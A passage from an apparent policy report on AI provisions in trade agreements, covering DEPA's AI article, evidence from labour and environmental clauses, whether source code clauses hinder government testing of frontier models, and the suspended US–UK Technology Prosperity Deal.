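| They "recognise" the importance of ethical and governance frameworks for "trusted, safe and responsible use" | Nothing, though it may help an arbitrator to interpret the rest |
| They "acknowledge the benefits" of mutual understanding and, ultimately, of internationally aligned frameworks | Nothing |
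| They "shall endeavour to promote" the adoption of such frameworks | Make a genuine attempt to promote them |
| When they adopt frameworks, they "shall endeavour to take into consideration" internationally recognised principles or guidelines | Make a genuine attempt to consider the principles, with freedom to depart from them |

Only the last two rows contain a promise, and "endeavour" weakens both. According to Sisto and van der Marel, the researchers who maintain TAPED treat "shall" on its own as a sign of a binding commitment, but code "shall endeavour" as non-binding. That rule is sensible for coding hundreds of treaties, but it simplifies the law a little, because a party that has promised to try could still break the promise by doing nothing.

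The promise is to promote governance frameworks, which can be voluntary. If Chile complained that New Zealand had failed to promote one, New Zealand could point to a guide for companies or a set of principles for government departments, and would probably win. It would not have to show that any company had followed the guide or that any AI system had become safer as a result.

The parties list explainability, transparency, fairness and human-centred values as examples of the principles they mean. These closely match headings in the OECD's AI principles of 2019, but the parties do not name that document or any other outside document.

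DEPA's dispute settlement procedure applies to the AI article. An annex exempts four other articles, on equal treatment of digital products, encryption, data flows and the location of computers. The parties can therefore go to arbitration under DEPA over a promise to try to promote AI frameworks, but not over much firmer promises about data. They probably exempted the four articles because all three had already accepted duties on those subjects in the trans-Pacific trade agreement that replaced the TPP, and saw no need for a second route to arbitration.

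The article also states that the purpose of aligning national frameworks is to make AI easier to adopt and use across borders. The text includes the word "safe", but the parties do not define it or connect it to any particular danger. The text does not mention frontier AI, joint testing or incident reports. This is unsurprising because it dates from 2020, three years before any government founded an AI safety institute.

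### Where later clauses go further

The British agreements are somewhat more specific than DEPA. According to ESCAP's staff, the UK's agreements with Australia, New Zealand and Singapore refer to either the OECD principles or the Global Partnership on AI. Naming a source gives officials and arbitrators a text to consult, and the OECD can revise its principles, as it did in 2024, without the parties having to reopen the treaty. But the principles are broad enough to suit very different national policies.

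In the agreements with Singapore and New Zealand, the parties also emphasise risk management, interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together) and technological neutrality (not favouring or burdening one technology over another). Risk management is the closest of these to safety work, while technological neutrality could complicate it. For example, Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a licence for models trained with more than a set amount of computation, which would single out a particular kind of system. A government could defend the requirement as a response to risk, and the agreements' wording is soft enough that it would face little risk from arbitration. But a trading partner that disliked the rule could still cite the wording on technological neutrality when objecting to it.

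The other common addition is cooperation. According to ESCAP, it typically covers sharing research, encouraging responsible use by businesses, finding commercial opportunities, and investing in research and development. The WTO describes a similar range and adds that only a few agreements commit the parties to work together on AI research, development and investment. These stronger commitments therefore mostly concern building and selling AI.

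Neither ESCAP nor the WTO lists frontier models, joint testing or incident reports among the usual contents of AI clauses. Their accounts are summaries, so they may omit an unusual clause that covers one of these topics.

The cybersecurity clause, which is about ten times as common as the AI clause, may be a better model for incident reporting. According to *TAPED Codebook* (Burri and Vasquez Callo-Müller, 2025), the parties typically agree to strengthen the national bodies that respond to computer security incidents, and to use existing channels to identify and limit malicious intrusions. These clauses are usually soft as well, but they refer to existing bodies and to work those bodies do every day. An AI clause could similarly name the two countries' safety institutes and the kinds of finding they should pass to each other.

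Negotiators may think that AI safety belongs outside trade agreements. The WTO examined 11 international initiatives on AI, such as the Bletchley declaration and the G7 code of conduct, and found that ten of them dealt with AI safety. Most did not explicitly mention trade. Governments have also pursued common test methods outside trade policy, through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which ten of them set up in 2024.

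Future clauses seem likely to keep the commercial emphasis. A Japanese-led project at APEC, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, is running from March 2026 to March 2027 to collect ideas for AI provisions in future trade agreements. The project summary describes its subject as provisions on AI "adoption". China and the United States both co-sponsor the project, although they agree on little else in this field.

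### What the trade study measured

Arguments for more AI clauses are most likely to cite the figures in Sisto and van der Marel's paper. They estimate that binding AI-related provisions are associated with about 13 per cent more trade in the sectors that use AI most, and non-binding ones with about 12 per cent more. If that is right, non-binding clauses are nearly as useful to exporters as binding ones.

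Their treaty data come from a version of TAPED that covers more than 430 agreements concluded between 2000 and 2022. After selecting 22 types of provision and removing expired agreements, they were left with 537 provisions, 60 per cent of them binding. They sorted these into five groups: customs duties, data protection, data flows, intellectual property, and a mixed group of newer subjects. The last group contains the clauses that name AI, along with provisions on competition policy, data sharing, technical standards and mutual recognition.

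An agreement's "depth" is essentially a count of the listed provisions it contains, scaled from zero to one. Sisto and van der Marel calculated it separately for binding and non-binding provisions. They then took OECD data on trade in goods and services and kept only the sectors where the share of firms using AI was at or above the median in a 2021 European survey. Among these sectors, the share ranged from 7 per cent in wood, paper and printing to 28 per cent in information technology.

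The estimate comes from a gravity model, the standard tool for studying trade agreements. It starts from the observation that large economies trade more, as do economies close to each other. This version controls for anything that affected all of a country's exports or all of its imports in a given year, for the permanent features of each pair of countries, and for any steady trend in the trade between them. The remaining variation shows whether trade rose more in pairs with deeper provisions.

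For binding provisions, the model's coefficients are 0.150 for depth and −0.026 for having an agreement of this kind with no depth. For an agreement at the top of the depth scale, the combined effect is exp(0.150 − 0.026) − 1, or 13.2 per cent. For non-binding provisions, the coefficients are 0.131 and −0.019, which gives 11.8 per cent at the top of the scale. Halfway up the scale, the same formula gives about 5 per cent in both cases.

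There are several reasons to doubt that the provisions caused the extra trade:

- Both main results are significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than the 5 per cent that economists usually prefer.
- When Sisto and van der Marel add lagged variables, to allow for slow adjustment, the main effects lose significance. They also do so when the model includes leads, which test whether trade rose before the provisions began. The paper's conclusion nevertheless counts both tests among those that the results survive.
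- Countries that expect their digital trade to grow have more reason to negotiate deep agreements. The statistical controls remove part of this problem, but probably not all of it.
- The survey of AI use dates from the end of the period, so trade may have influenced which sectors adopted AI.

Another version of the model, which uses all sectors weighted by AI use, gives stronger statistical results. The estimated effect is between 12.5 and 13.5 per cent for binding provisions and about 8.5 per cent for non-binding ones. Sisto and van der Marel get these percentages by multiplying a small coefficient by 12.17, the average number of digital trade agreements per country, so the figures are hard to compare with the main estimates.

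The 12 and 13 per cent are estimates for digital trade rules in general, and the AI clauses that ESCAP counted cannot have contributed much to them. The trade figures stop in 2020, and almost none of the clauses that name AI had been in force by then. The China–Mauritius agreement and DEPA both took effect only in January 2021. Among binding provisions, the significant effects come from customs duties and data protection. Among non-binding ones, they come from data flows and the mixed group, where clauses on standards and data sharing far outweigh those on AI.

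The study measures the value of exports, so even a secure estimate of the effect on trade would not show any effect on safety. If two countries agree to accept each other's product tests, trade will probably rise whether the tests are strict or useless, because companies save the cost of a second test. Studying safety would require other data, such as how many models the authorities examined before release, how many dangerous faults they found, or how quickly one government warned another. Nobody has collected such data for countries with and without AI clauses, and so few clauses are in force that there would be little to compare.

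### Labour and environment clauses

Trade agreements have dealt with labour and the environment for much longer than with AI. The North American Free Trade Agreement of 1994 had a side agreement on each, and similar clauses are now common. Like AI clauses, they use a trade treaty to influence what a government does at home, so their record is the best available guide to what AI clauses might achieve.

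The most encouraging evidence concerns forests. In *Does Free Trade Increase Deforestation?* (2020), Abman and Lundberg followed 189 countries from 2001 to 2012 and found that forest loss rose significantly in the three years after a regional trade agreement took effect. Farmers who can sell abroad have a reason to clear more land. In *The Effectiveness of Environmental Provisions in Regional Trade Agreements*, Abman, Lundberg and Ruta used satellite estimates of forest loss and a database of treaty contents to compare agreements that had specific provisions on forests or biodiversity with similar agreements that had none. The provisions entirely offset the additional forest loss. They also limited the expansion of farmland, mainly in tropical developing countries with rich biodiversity.

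This is good evidence by the standards of the field, because satellites measure the outcome and governments can't alter the data. But governments that accept a forest clause may already care more about forests, and might have protected them without it. Abman, Lundberg and Ruta try to correct for this, but no statistical method can do so completely.

Evidence on labour clauses suggests that they lead governments to put more effort into enforcement. Dewan and Ronconi (2018), in *U.S. Free Trade Agreements and Enforcement of Labor Law in Latin America*, compared countries in the region that had signed an agreement with the United States with those that had not. Signing was associated with about 20 per cent more labour inspectors and almost 60 per cent more inspections. This does not establish that workers were better off, since inspections may not change working conditions.

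Some of the effect of these clauses may come before the treaty is signed. In *Ex Ante Due Diligence* (2012), Kim argued that governments seeking a trade agreement with the United States improve labour protections in advance to make themselves acceptable partners, and found evidence of such improvements before signature. If Kim is right, the prospect of market access causes much of the improvement, and the clause matters partly because it states what the stronger partner expects.

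A 1999 textile agreement between the United States and Cambodia rewarded compliance with labour standards. The United States limited garment imports by quota at the time, and it offered Cambodia a larger quota each year if its factories substantially complied with labour law and international standards. Inspectors from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, visited the factories and published what they found. The extra quota lost its value when the global quota system ended in 2005, although the ILO continued its inspections. Of these precedents, the agreement most resembles the testing of AI models, because outsiders had to enter private businesses to check on them. The agreement worked in an industry of many similar factories, in a small country that badly wanted to sell to one large market.

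### Two disputes over labour

Disputes over these clauses are rare, and two of them show how much depends on the wording.

In April 2008, American and Guatemalan trade unions complained that Guatemala was not enforcing its labour laws, although it had promised to in its trade agreement with the United States and other Central American countries. The US government requested formal consultations in 2010 and an arbitration panel in 2011. The two governments then agreed on an 18-step plan and suspended the case, but the United States, dissatisfied with the results, revived it in 2014. The panel ruled in June 2017, nine years after the unions' complaint.

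The United States lost. It had to prove that Guatemala's failure to enforce its laws was sustained or recurring and occurred "in a manner affecting trade". The panel accepted that Guatemala had not secured compliance with court orders protecting 74 workers at eight workplaces. But it found that the United States had proved an effect on trade at only one employer, and that a single case did not amount to a recurring failure. Guatemala therefore faced no penalty, even though the clause was binding and subject to full dispute settlement.

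American negotiators learned from this, and in the agreement with Mexico and Canada that replaced NAFTA, a panel must presume that a labour violation affects trade unless the accused government shows otherwise. The agreement also has a rapid procedure for disputes about workers' rights at individual plants, which the United States has used mainly against plants in Mexico. If a plant denies its workers the right to organise, the United States can withdraw tariff benefits from that plant's goods. In the first case, in 2021, workers at a General Motors plant in Silao got a new vote on their collective agreement, rejected the agreement and later chose an independent union.

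The EU's case against South Korea went differently, although the EU could not impose any trade penalty. The labour chapter of their agreement has its own procedure, which ends with a report by a panel of experts. South Korea had promised to respect the principle of freedom of association and to make "continued and sustained efforts" to ratify the ILO's fundamental conventions. It had still not ratified four of the eight when the EU asked for consultations in December 2018.

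In January 2021, the panel found that parts of South Korea's trade union law were inconsistent with freedom of association, for example because they excluded some self-employed and dismissed workers. South Korea had argued that the complaint fell outside the agreement because it did not concern trade, but the panel rejected this because the parties had not limited the promise to trade matters. The panel also held that the promise to make efforts towards ratification was a legal duty, but decided that South Korea had done enough to meet it.

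South Korea's parliament had already amended the union law in December 2020, and in April 2021 the country ratified three of the four missing conventions. The dispute probably helped, but it is hard to say how much, because the government of the time had itself promised to ratify them.

### What carries over to AI

The EU–Korea ruling is the most relevant to AI clauses, because "shall endeavour" in DEPA is the same type of promise as "continued and sustained efforts". An AI clause of this kind could therefore have some legal force, but the ruling suggests it would have little. South Korea satisfied the duty despite going years without ratifying, and a government would find it even easier to show that it had tried to promote a framework for AI.

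The successful clauses concerned definite outcomes, such as whether a forest was still standing or a ministry had more inspectors. Governments that sign an AI clause promise to encourage frameworks without specifying what those frameworks must contain. Even if the promise were firmer, the other party would struggle to check whether it had been kept, because the evidence is in companies' test results and internal reports.

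A duty to enforce one's own law, as in the Guatemalan case, would also work unevenly for AI. The EU could promise to enforce the AI Act, and a partner could judge whether it had. The same promise from the UK would mean little, since it has no general AI law to enforce. Negotiators would first have to agree on minimum standards that each side must write into its law.

Any requirement to show an effect on trade would exclude some of the most serious cases. If a company lost control of a model during internal testing, before selling it to anyone, the other government might be unable to show that any export was affected. The South Korean wording, which had no such requirement, would be the better template.

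The EU's panel could also draw on decades of ILO practice to decide what freedom of association requires. AI has no similar body of practice, and Khorana and Mahate note that it lacks any global declaration or binding multilateral framework comparable to the agreements that support environmental clauses. An arbitrator who had to decide whether a model was "safe" would have little to rely on beyond the OECD's general principles.

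Arbitration is also too slow to settle whether a particular model should go on sale. The Guatemalan case took nine years and the South Korean case took two, whereas the voluntary American review of frontier models gives the government at most 30 days before release. Arbitration might still correct a persistent failure to run a testing programme. The factory-level procedure in North America would suit AI better because it is faster and deals with one business at a time. But its penalty is the loss of tariff benefits on physical goods, and most AI models reach foreign customers as online services, which have no tariff to restore.

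Trade bodies also do less visible work, some of which may transfer more easily to AI safety. In WTO committees, governments raise concerns about each other's rules, sometimes while these are still drafts, and often settle the matter without a dispute. The WTO counts more than 71 such concerns about chips and other goods related to AI. In its services council, the natural place to discuss AI services, members had raised only six concerns about the digital economy by 2025. Many of the recent ones were hard to resolve because governments justified their measures on grounds of national security, and they would probably do the same for frontier AI.

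Judging by this record, a useful AI clause would set a duty that outsiders can check. For example, two governments could promise to name a contact point and to report serious AI incidents to each other within a fixed number of days. Each would know whether the other had a contact point and whether it answered, but neither could easily discover an incident that the other concealed or that a company never reported to its own government.

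## Whether source code clauses stop governments from testing AI models

Most AI clauses are only promises to try. The source code clause, often in the same digital trade chapter, is a firm promise that neither government will demand the source code of software owned by the other country's people or companies. AISI and its American counterpart test models with the developer's consent, so the promise does not currently affect them. It would matter if a country made testing compulsory.

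### Why exporters want the clause and how it works

Source code is the set of instructions that programmers write. Companies usually keep it secret and sell software in a form that only a machine can read, because a rival could use the source code to copy the product or search for weaknesses. Some governments have made foreign companies disclose proprietary technology before they could do business. A company can sue a thief under trade secret law, but that is little help if local law requires disclosure. Source code clauses are aimed at such laws. BSA, a software industry group, listed the protection of source code and algorithms among the gains of USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that replaced NAFTA.

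Jones and colleagues describe exceptions to the ban at three levels. Some, in the clause itself, name the authorities that may still demand code. Others apply to the whole digital trade chapter. Most chapters exclude government procurement, for instance, so a ministry that buys a model can insist on seeing its code. The exclusion may not cover the model's developer, however, if the ministry buys another company's product built on that model. The widest exceptions apply to the entire treaty. They generally follow the WTO's agreement on services, which allows measures necessary to protect public order or human life and health. A separate exception covers essential security interests.

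The table compares six clauses. The USMCA text comes from the International Trade Administration's *Chapter 19 Digital Trade* (2023), the UK–India text from the UK government's *Chapter 12 Digital Trade*, and the EU–Australia text from the World Trade Institute's *Australia - EU FTA* (2026). The EU–India entry follows Kushe's account in *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance* (2026). CPTPP is the trans-Pacific agreement that the UK joined in December 2024.

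| Agreement | What governments may not demand | Who may still demand code, and when |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Source code of mass-market software, as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | Nobody, though a government may make a company change its code to comply with the law |
| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Source code, and algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | Regulators and courts, for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" |
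| EU–UK, Article 207 | Source code, for any purpose | Courts and competition authorities; regulators, under laws on public safety "with regard to users online" |
| UK–India, Article 12.15 | Source code, and algorithms embedded in it, for any purpose | Regulators, courts, tribunals and designated conformity assessment bodies, to support or follow up an investigation, inspection, examination or case |
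| EU–India, Article 9.9 | Source code, as a condition of import, export, distribution, sale or use | Authorities, for an investigation, inspection, examination or case with a legitimate policy aim; competition authorities |
| EU–Australia, Article 11.13 | Source code, for any purpose | Regulators, police, courts and conformity assessment bodies, "at any time" for an investigation, inspection, examination or case |

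A conformity assessment body checks whether a product meets a standard. The first four agreements are in force. The UK–India agreement took effect on 15 July 2026, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *UK-India CETA Chapter 12* (2025). The European Commission's *EU-India Free Trade Agreement* (2026) says negotiations with India ended on 27 January 2026, and talks with Australia ended on 24 March. Neither text is final until the parties sign it. The Week's *India-EU FTA* (2026) also reports an exception for critical infrastructure in the Indian text, which Kushe does not mention.

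### Whose models the clauses protect

Each clause protects only software whose owner comes from another party to the agreement. This matters for frontier AI because most of the developers are American, and neither the UK nor the EU has a source code clause with the United States. The UK would need a new law to demand OpenAI's training code, but the demand would not break any source code clause. A demand to Mistral, the French developer, would fall under the EU–UK agreement. A clause could also apply if a developer held its software through a subsidiary in a country that has one.

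Canada and Mexico, by contrast, have promised in USMCA not to demand the source code of American software, and they buy most of their frontier AI from American companies.

The US government withdrew its support for source code rules in October 2023, although it had written one into USMCA. The e-commerce text that WTO negotiators settled on in July 2024 has no such rule. In New Zealand, the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, found that the CPTPP clause did not adequately address Māori concerns about bias in algorithms and training data. Jones and colleagues report that New Zealand then stopped negotiating source code clauses, and its agreement with the UK has none.

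The second Trump administration has revived the source code rule in several reciprocal trade deals. The October 2025 deal with Malaysia covers technology and other proprietary knowledge as well as source code and algorithms. These promises bind the partner country and protect American companies, which are the most likely targets of any foreign testing law.

### Three levels of access to a model

Suppose Canada required a regulator to test frontier models before their release there, and the US government took up an American developer's complaint about the law under USMCA. The outcome would depend first on what the regulator wanted to see.

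The lightest form of testing is to send the model prompts and study its answers, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program communicate with another. Jones and colleagues warn that even a fairly narrow definition of "source code" might include APIs, because these contain code that outsiders use. That would make it unclear whether source code clauses allow even this kind of testing. The risk seems small, though, because a tester needs a password and instructions, as any paying customer does, but doesn't need to read the code behind the interface. Asking for a version of the model without its safeguards would not mean asking for source code either.

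A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they largely determine how it responds. A tester who has them can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, or trace what happens inside it as it produces an answer. None of the four clauses in force mentions weights, so a panel would have to decide whether they count as source code.

Source code clauses probably don't stop governments from testing AI models, because a model's weights are probably not source code. Programmers don't write weights the way they write source code, and the EU's AI Act describes weights as "parameters" in its rules for open-source models. USMCA also protects algorithms, but only those expressed in source code. Its definition of an algorithm, "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result", might describe a trained model, but developers normally store the weights in a separate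 file that the code loads. The argument is easier to make under the UK–India text, where a footnote excludes any expression of an algorithm outside the source code. A file of weights could well be such an expression.

The developer would still have an arguable case. Jones and colleagues point out that computer scientists have no settled definition of source code, and that some use "code" for machine learning models because a computer can execute them. The Vienna Convention, which governs how treaties are interpreted, also requires a panel to consider the clause's purpose. If the purpose is to protect a company's most valuable secrets, the case for covering weights is stronger than the case for covering most source code. Someone who steals the weights can run the model at once, without the data and huge amount of computing power needed to rebuild it from stolen training code.

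The Malaysian deal largely removes this uncertainty in the developer's favour, because weights are clearly proprietary technology even if they aren't source code. In North America, the *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade*, by ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals, lists an AI-specific interpretation or side letter on source code and weights as a possible change to the USMCA. That is speculation, but it suggests that trade specialists regard the status of weights as an open question, which a side letter could settle either way.

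A regulator might want access to the training code to check how the developer filtered dangerous material out of the training data, or which behaviour it rewarded. Training code is source code on any definition, so source code clauses are an obstacle here, but USMCA may leave a gap. It bans demands for code as a condition for the sale or use of "that software, or of products containing that software". The developer sells access to the finished model, which does not contain the training code, and keeps that code at home. Canada could argue that it had set no condition on the sale of the training code, since nobody was selling it. The United States would reply that this reading defeats the purpose of the clause. The EU–UK and UK–India clauses have no such gap, because they ban the demand whether or not it is tied to a sale.

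### Whether the exceptions cover routine tests

If the clause does apply, the regulator needs an exception. In the Canadian example, much would depend on the word "specific". According to Jones and colleagues, critics say that USMCA allows access only case by case and does not allow checks that apply to every model before release. They could argue that the word "specific" must limit the exception in some way, and that a rule requiring everyone to submit their code is not specific.

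But USMCA does not require the regulator to suspect anyone of breaking the law. In ordinary English, "inspection" and "examination" both describe routine checks, such as an official's inspection of a restaurant kitchen. A Canadian law could say that the regulator will examine each frontier model before release and may ask for particular code when the examination requires it. Each request would concern one model and one examination. A law that made every developer file all its code in a government archive would be much harder to defend.

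The critics disagree about what the newer wording allows. Kushe calls the exceptions in the EU–India agreement "reactive by design" and thinks they allow access only once a case or investigation is under way. Jones and colleagues read very similar words in the UK's agreement with Ukraine as allowing checks both before and after release. The second reading fits the text better, since Kushe's own account of the EU–India exceptions includes inspections and examinations. The EU–Australia text is the clearest because it includes the phrase "at any time".

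Kushe also argues that the EU–India agreement is lopsided, because the EU can examine high-risk systems under its AI Act while India has given up the power to do the same. But both sides make the same promise, and the imbalance is better explained by the EU having a statute that India lacks. If the exception covers inspections under the AI Act, it should also cover inspections under a similar Indian law, which India remains free to pass. Kushe is more convincing in saying that the text should have mentioned algorithmic accountability, as the UK–India agreement does. A footnote in that agreement confirms that authorities may demand code under rules "designed to promote algorithmic accountability", but only in connection with an investigation, inspection or similar procedure.

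British legislation would face a difficulty because the UK–India exception covers regulators, courts, tribunals and designated conformity assessment bodies, and AISI is currently none of these. A minister would have to give AISI regulatory powers or designate it as an assessment body before it could demand code from an Indian developer. Jones and colleagues add that British agreements of this type leave "designated conformity assessment body" undefined, so it is unclear whether private auditing firms, an industry the UK government has hoped to build, could qualify.

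The EU–UK agreement has the most awkward exception for frontier AI. Suppose the UK demanded Mistral's training code to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The UK would say that its law concerned public safety. The EU could answer that the exception covers public safety only "with regard to users online", and that the victims of an epidemic might never have used the model. The UK could then fall back on the treaty's general exceptions, which Article 207 expressly extends to certification procedures. Under CPTPP, the UK would have to rely mainly on general exceptions from the start, because that agreement's source code clause has no exception for access. However, the clause might not cover a specialised model, since it applies only to mass-market software.

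General exceptions usually require a government to show that its measure is necessary. Jones and colleagues quote one group of legal scholars who conclude that regulators should demand source code only in exceptional, high-risk situations. A test for help with biological weapons ought to meet that standard, since human life is at stake. It would be harder to show that no less intrusive test would do. Technology companies say that testers can learn what they need without the code, and a panel that believed them would probably find the demand unnecessary. A regulator would therefore be wise to test the model through its interface first and ask for code only after recording what those tests had missed.

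Governments could also invoke national security. USMCA lets a party take measures that it considers necessary for its essential security interests, which leaves the judgement largely to that party. The UK–India agreement also has a security exception, which the Indian Ministry of Commerce and Industry's *India UK CETA Synopsis of Key Chapters* (2025) says extends to critical public infrastructure. The EU–UK exception is narrower and lists specific situations, such as arms traffic, war and other emergencies in international relations. A government could plausibly rely on the broader exceptions to test a model for cyberattack or weapons capabilities, but not to test a hiring tool for bias.

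### Article 92 of the AI Act

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has obtained are not enough to show whether the developer is complying with the Act. The Commission can also evaluate models to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, especially after a warning from its panel of scientific experts.

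The Commission may then request access "through APIs or through further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Each request must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set a deadline. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work.

These powers would fit even the strict wording of USMCA fairly comfortably if the EU were a party to it. The Commission asks about a particular model, for a stated reason, as part of an evaluation. Access is not a condition of sale, because the developer can release the model without the Commission's approval. Giving access to appointed experts fits less well, since USMCA refers to making the code available "to the regulatory body". The EU–UK agreement could be a bigger obstacle if the developer were British, because not every systemic risk concerns the safety of users online.

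Article 92 therefore shows that a government can have a serious power to examine models and still comply with most of these clauses. It doesn't show whether a government could comply while requiring the developer to pass a test before release, as in the Canadian example.

There is also some evidence that trade commitments affected the Act while it was in draft. Jones and colleagues cite a 2023 report by the news site Euractiv that the EU limited its rules on access to source code to keep them consistent with its trade agreements. The final Act does restrict access. Under Article 74, national authorities can see the source code of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. Many regulators might be willing to try other tests first anyway. But if the report is right, the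 clauses shaped a major AI law without any government bringing a case.

### No ruling so far

No arbitration panel appears to have ruled on a source code clause. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that USMCA made access to code "difficult or potentially impossible", but conceded that nobody had tested the point, according to the record on openparliament.ca. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank critical of the agreement, says more cautiously that the clause "could impede" regulation of AI and social media algorithms. The Trade Justice Movement, a British coalition of campaign groups, has raised similar objections to the UK's digital trade rules.

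Defenders of the clause can point out that every agreement in the table except CPTPP lets some public authority demand code, and that the lists of authorities have generally grown longer. Governments do not always explain these powers well. The Department for Business and Trade's summary of the UK–India chapter says that software owners "cannot be made to transfer or disclose source code", although Article 12.15 lists several authorities that can make them do so.

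The wording of the clauses favours the defenders for most frontier testing. Interface tests almost certainly fall outside the clauses, and weights probably do. The agreements of the 2020s generally allow a regulator to examine a particular model's training code. The critics are right about CPTPP, about tests by private auditors and other outsiders, and about the harm caused by uncertainty. A government may drop a new testing law when its lawyers first mention the risk of a dispute, even though it might have won before a panel after two years of argument.

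### How the critics would redraft the clause

The trade secret rules that Jones and colleagues propose to replace the clause could build on existing WTO law, which already requires governments to protect confidential business information against use "contrary to honest commercial practices". Trade agreements could repeat that duty for source code and exempt regulators dealing with harms from AI. A company could then take legal action against a competitor that stole its code, but could not use the treaty to object to a safety test. Exporters would resist the change mainly because their protection would depend on courts in the partner country.

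If the clause stays, Jones and colleagues want it to preserve the exceptions in copyright law, such as the right to take a program apart to make another program work with it. They would also add an article on the right to regulate, with a binding promise to respect measures against the harms and risks of AI. The UK could seek better wording in its existing treaties, starting with the review of CPTPP.

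Kushe's proposals for India deal more directly with how an audit works. The agreement would name algorithmic accountability as a legitimate aim and set conditions for testing systems before release and at intervals afterwards. Companies would have to keep their code, logs and records of inputs and outputs, and hand them over on lawful request. The parties would also agree on what counts as a fixed version of a system, because a developer may retrain a model so often that the version under examination no longer exists. India could raise these proposals at the agreement's five-year review.

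None of these drafts settles whether weights count as source code, which is the most important question for frontier testing. The parties could settle it with a single sentence stating that "source code" does not include the parameters of a trained model, and that a public body may examine those parameters under safeguards against theft. The United States would be the hardest government to persuade, since its recent deals protect more of its developers' technology. Canada and Mexico would also have to raise the subject while the future of USMCA is in doubt. The Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026) warns that the review which began this year could lead to the revision or phasing out of the whole agreement.

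## The US–UK technology deal, which was made to depend on trade talks

The UK and the United States have no free trade agreement, so they have no digital trade chapter that could include a clause on AI or source code. Their broadest joint text on technology is a memorandum of understanding, the Technology Prosperity Deal, which covers AI, civil nuclear power, fusion and quantum computing. President Trump and Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, signed it at Chequers on 18 September 2025. The two governments wrote that it would take effect only alongside progress in their trade talks, and by mid-December the United States had suspended it because of trade disputes. The deal is therefore one of the few cases in which governments have linked work on AI safety to trade.

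### What the memorandum promises

The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* lists eight areas of cooperation on AI, and only the last concerns the two governments' testing bodies, CAISI and AISI. The governments intend to advance the bodies' partnership "towards a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". The two bodies would work towards best practice in metrology (the science of measurement) and in standards for AI models, better understand what the most advanced models can do, and exchange staff.

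All of this could help safety. If two institutes measure a model's hacking skill in different ways, they may reach different conclusions without knowing why. But the governments did not say how many models the institutes would test, when they would start or whether they would share the results, and did not mention incident reports. The word "safety" appears in the nuclear part of the text but not in the AI part. The omission may not mean much, since both institutes had dropped the word from their names earlier in 2025 and still tested for dangerous capabilities.

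Most of the other seven areas concern building, using and selling AI. The governments would promote exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models" and support "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". They also planned joint research programmes in biotechnology, medicine and fusion, and a partnership between their space agencies that might build AI models for missions to the Moon and Mars. They intended to use their expertise in evaluation "to enable adoption and advance our collective security", so testing was partly meant to get more people to use AI. The White House's press summary, *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom*, had a similar emphasis, and quoted Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, as saying the United States was "exporting its world-class tech stack".

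The memorandum creates no legal obligations and commits neither government to spend money. Either government can end it by written notice, which takes effect on an agreed date or, if none is agreed, after 180 days. Those terms are ordinary for a memorandum, but the timing clause is unusual. Under it, the memorandum "becomes operative alongside substantive progress being made to formalize and implement" the Economic Prosperity Deal, the tariff arrangement that the two governments announced in May 2025, which was not legally binding either.

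The governments did not define "substantive progress" or say who would judge it. It is also unclear whether they needed progress only at the start or throughout the work. In practice each government could decide for itself, and one that was unhappy with the trade talks could hold back without giving the 180 days' notice. The same sentence left the timetable without a starting date. A ministerial working group was to meet within six months of the memorandum becoming operative, and the first annual review was due within twelve, so neither deadline would apply if the memorandum never became operative.

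### Suspension and partial restart

British officials confirmed on 16 December 2025 that the United States had paused the deal, according to Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025). The New York Times, which first reported the pause, said American officials were frustrated by Britain's online safety rules, its digital services tax and its restrictions on food imports. None of these complaints concerned AISI or model testing. The White House did not immediately comment, so the reasons come from press accounts of its officials' views.

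British ministers replied that they would not negotiate away the tax or the digital rules, and that the May deal already let in more American beef without lowering food standards. Peter Kyle, the trade secretary, had visited the United States the week before, and the two sides had agreed to continue talks in January. In the wider trade talks, discussions on steel had stalled, but the governments had reached a framework deal on pharmaceuticals earlier that month, which Washington could have counted as substantive progress.

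The $40 billion in the headlines is what companies such as Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI pledged to invest in Britain. They announced these pledges alongside the memorandum, which does not contain them. Kirkwood reports that some of the pledges have since fallen through.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that senior officials had tentatively restarted work on the deal. According to Reuters, which could not verify the report, they were discussing civil nuclear technology and a joint summit on fusion. Neither Reuters nor Kirkwood reports any restart of the AI work, and at the end of October Kirkwood still described the revival as partial. The governments had evidently decided they could resume work on one part of the memorandum without the rest, although the sentence on timing covers the whole text.

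Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in the summer of 2026. Before taking office, Burnham had suggested he would enforce regulation more strongly and drop Starmer's enthusiasm for the technology industry, Kirkwood writes. But days before he became prime minister, British diplomats were trying to reassure Trump's officials that he would not target American technology firms, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). His government later signalled it was willing to discuss the digital services tax. The disputes over the tax and online safety were still unsettled in October, so the suspension had not yet brought about the changes the United States wanted.

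Burnham and Trump first met on 22 September 2026 in New York, according to the Associated Press' *Britain's Burnham seeks common ground with Trump at UN* (2026). Koopman's *Burnham and Trump strike UK-US defence AI deal* (2026) reports that Burnham used the trip to announce a new partnership with the United States on AI in defence. The two governments could therefore still make new AI arrangements while the AI part of the technology deal was on hold. Their military cooperation is much older than that deal and does not depend on the trade talks. However, a defence partnership is not necessarily a safety arrangement, since armed forces are mainly interested in using AI.

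### Whether the two institutes kept working together

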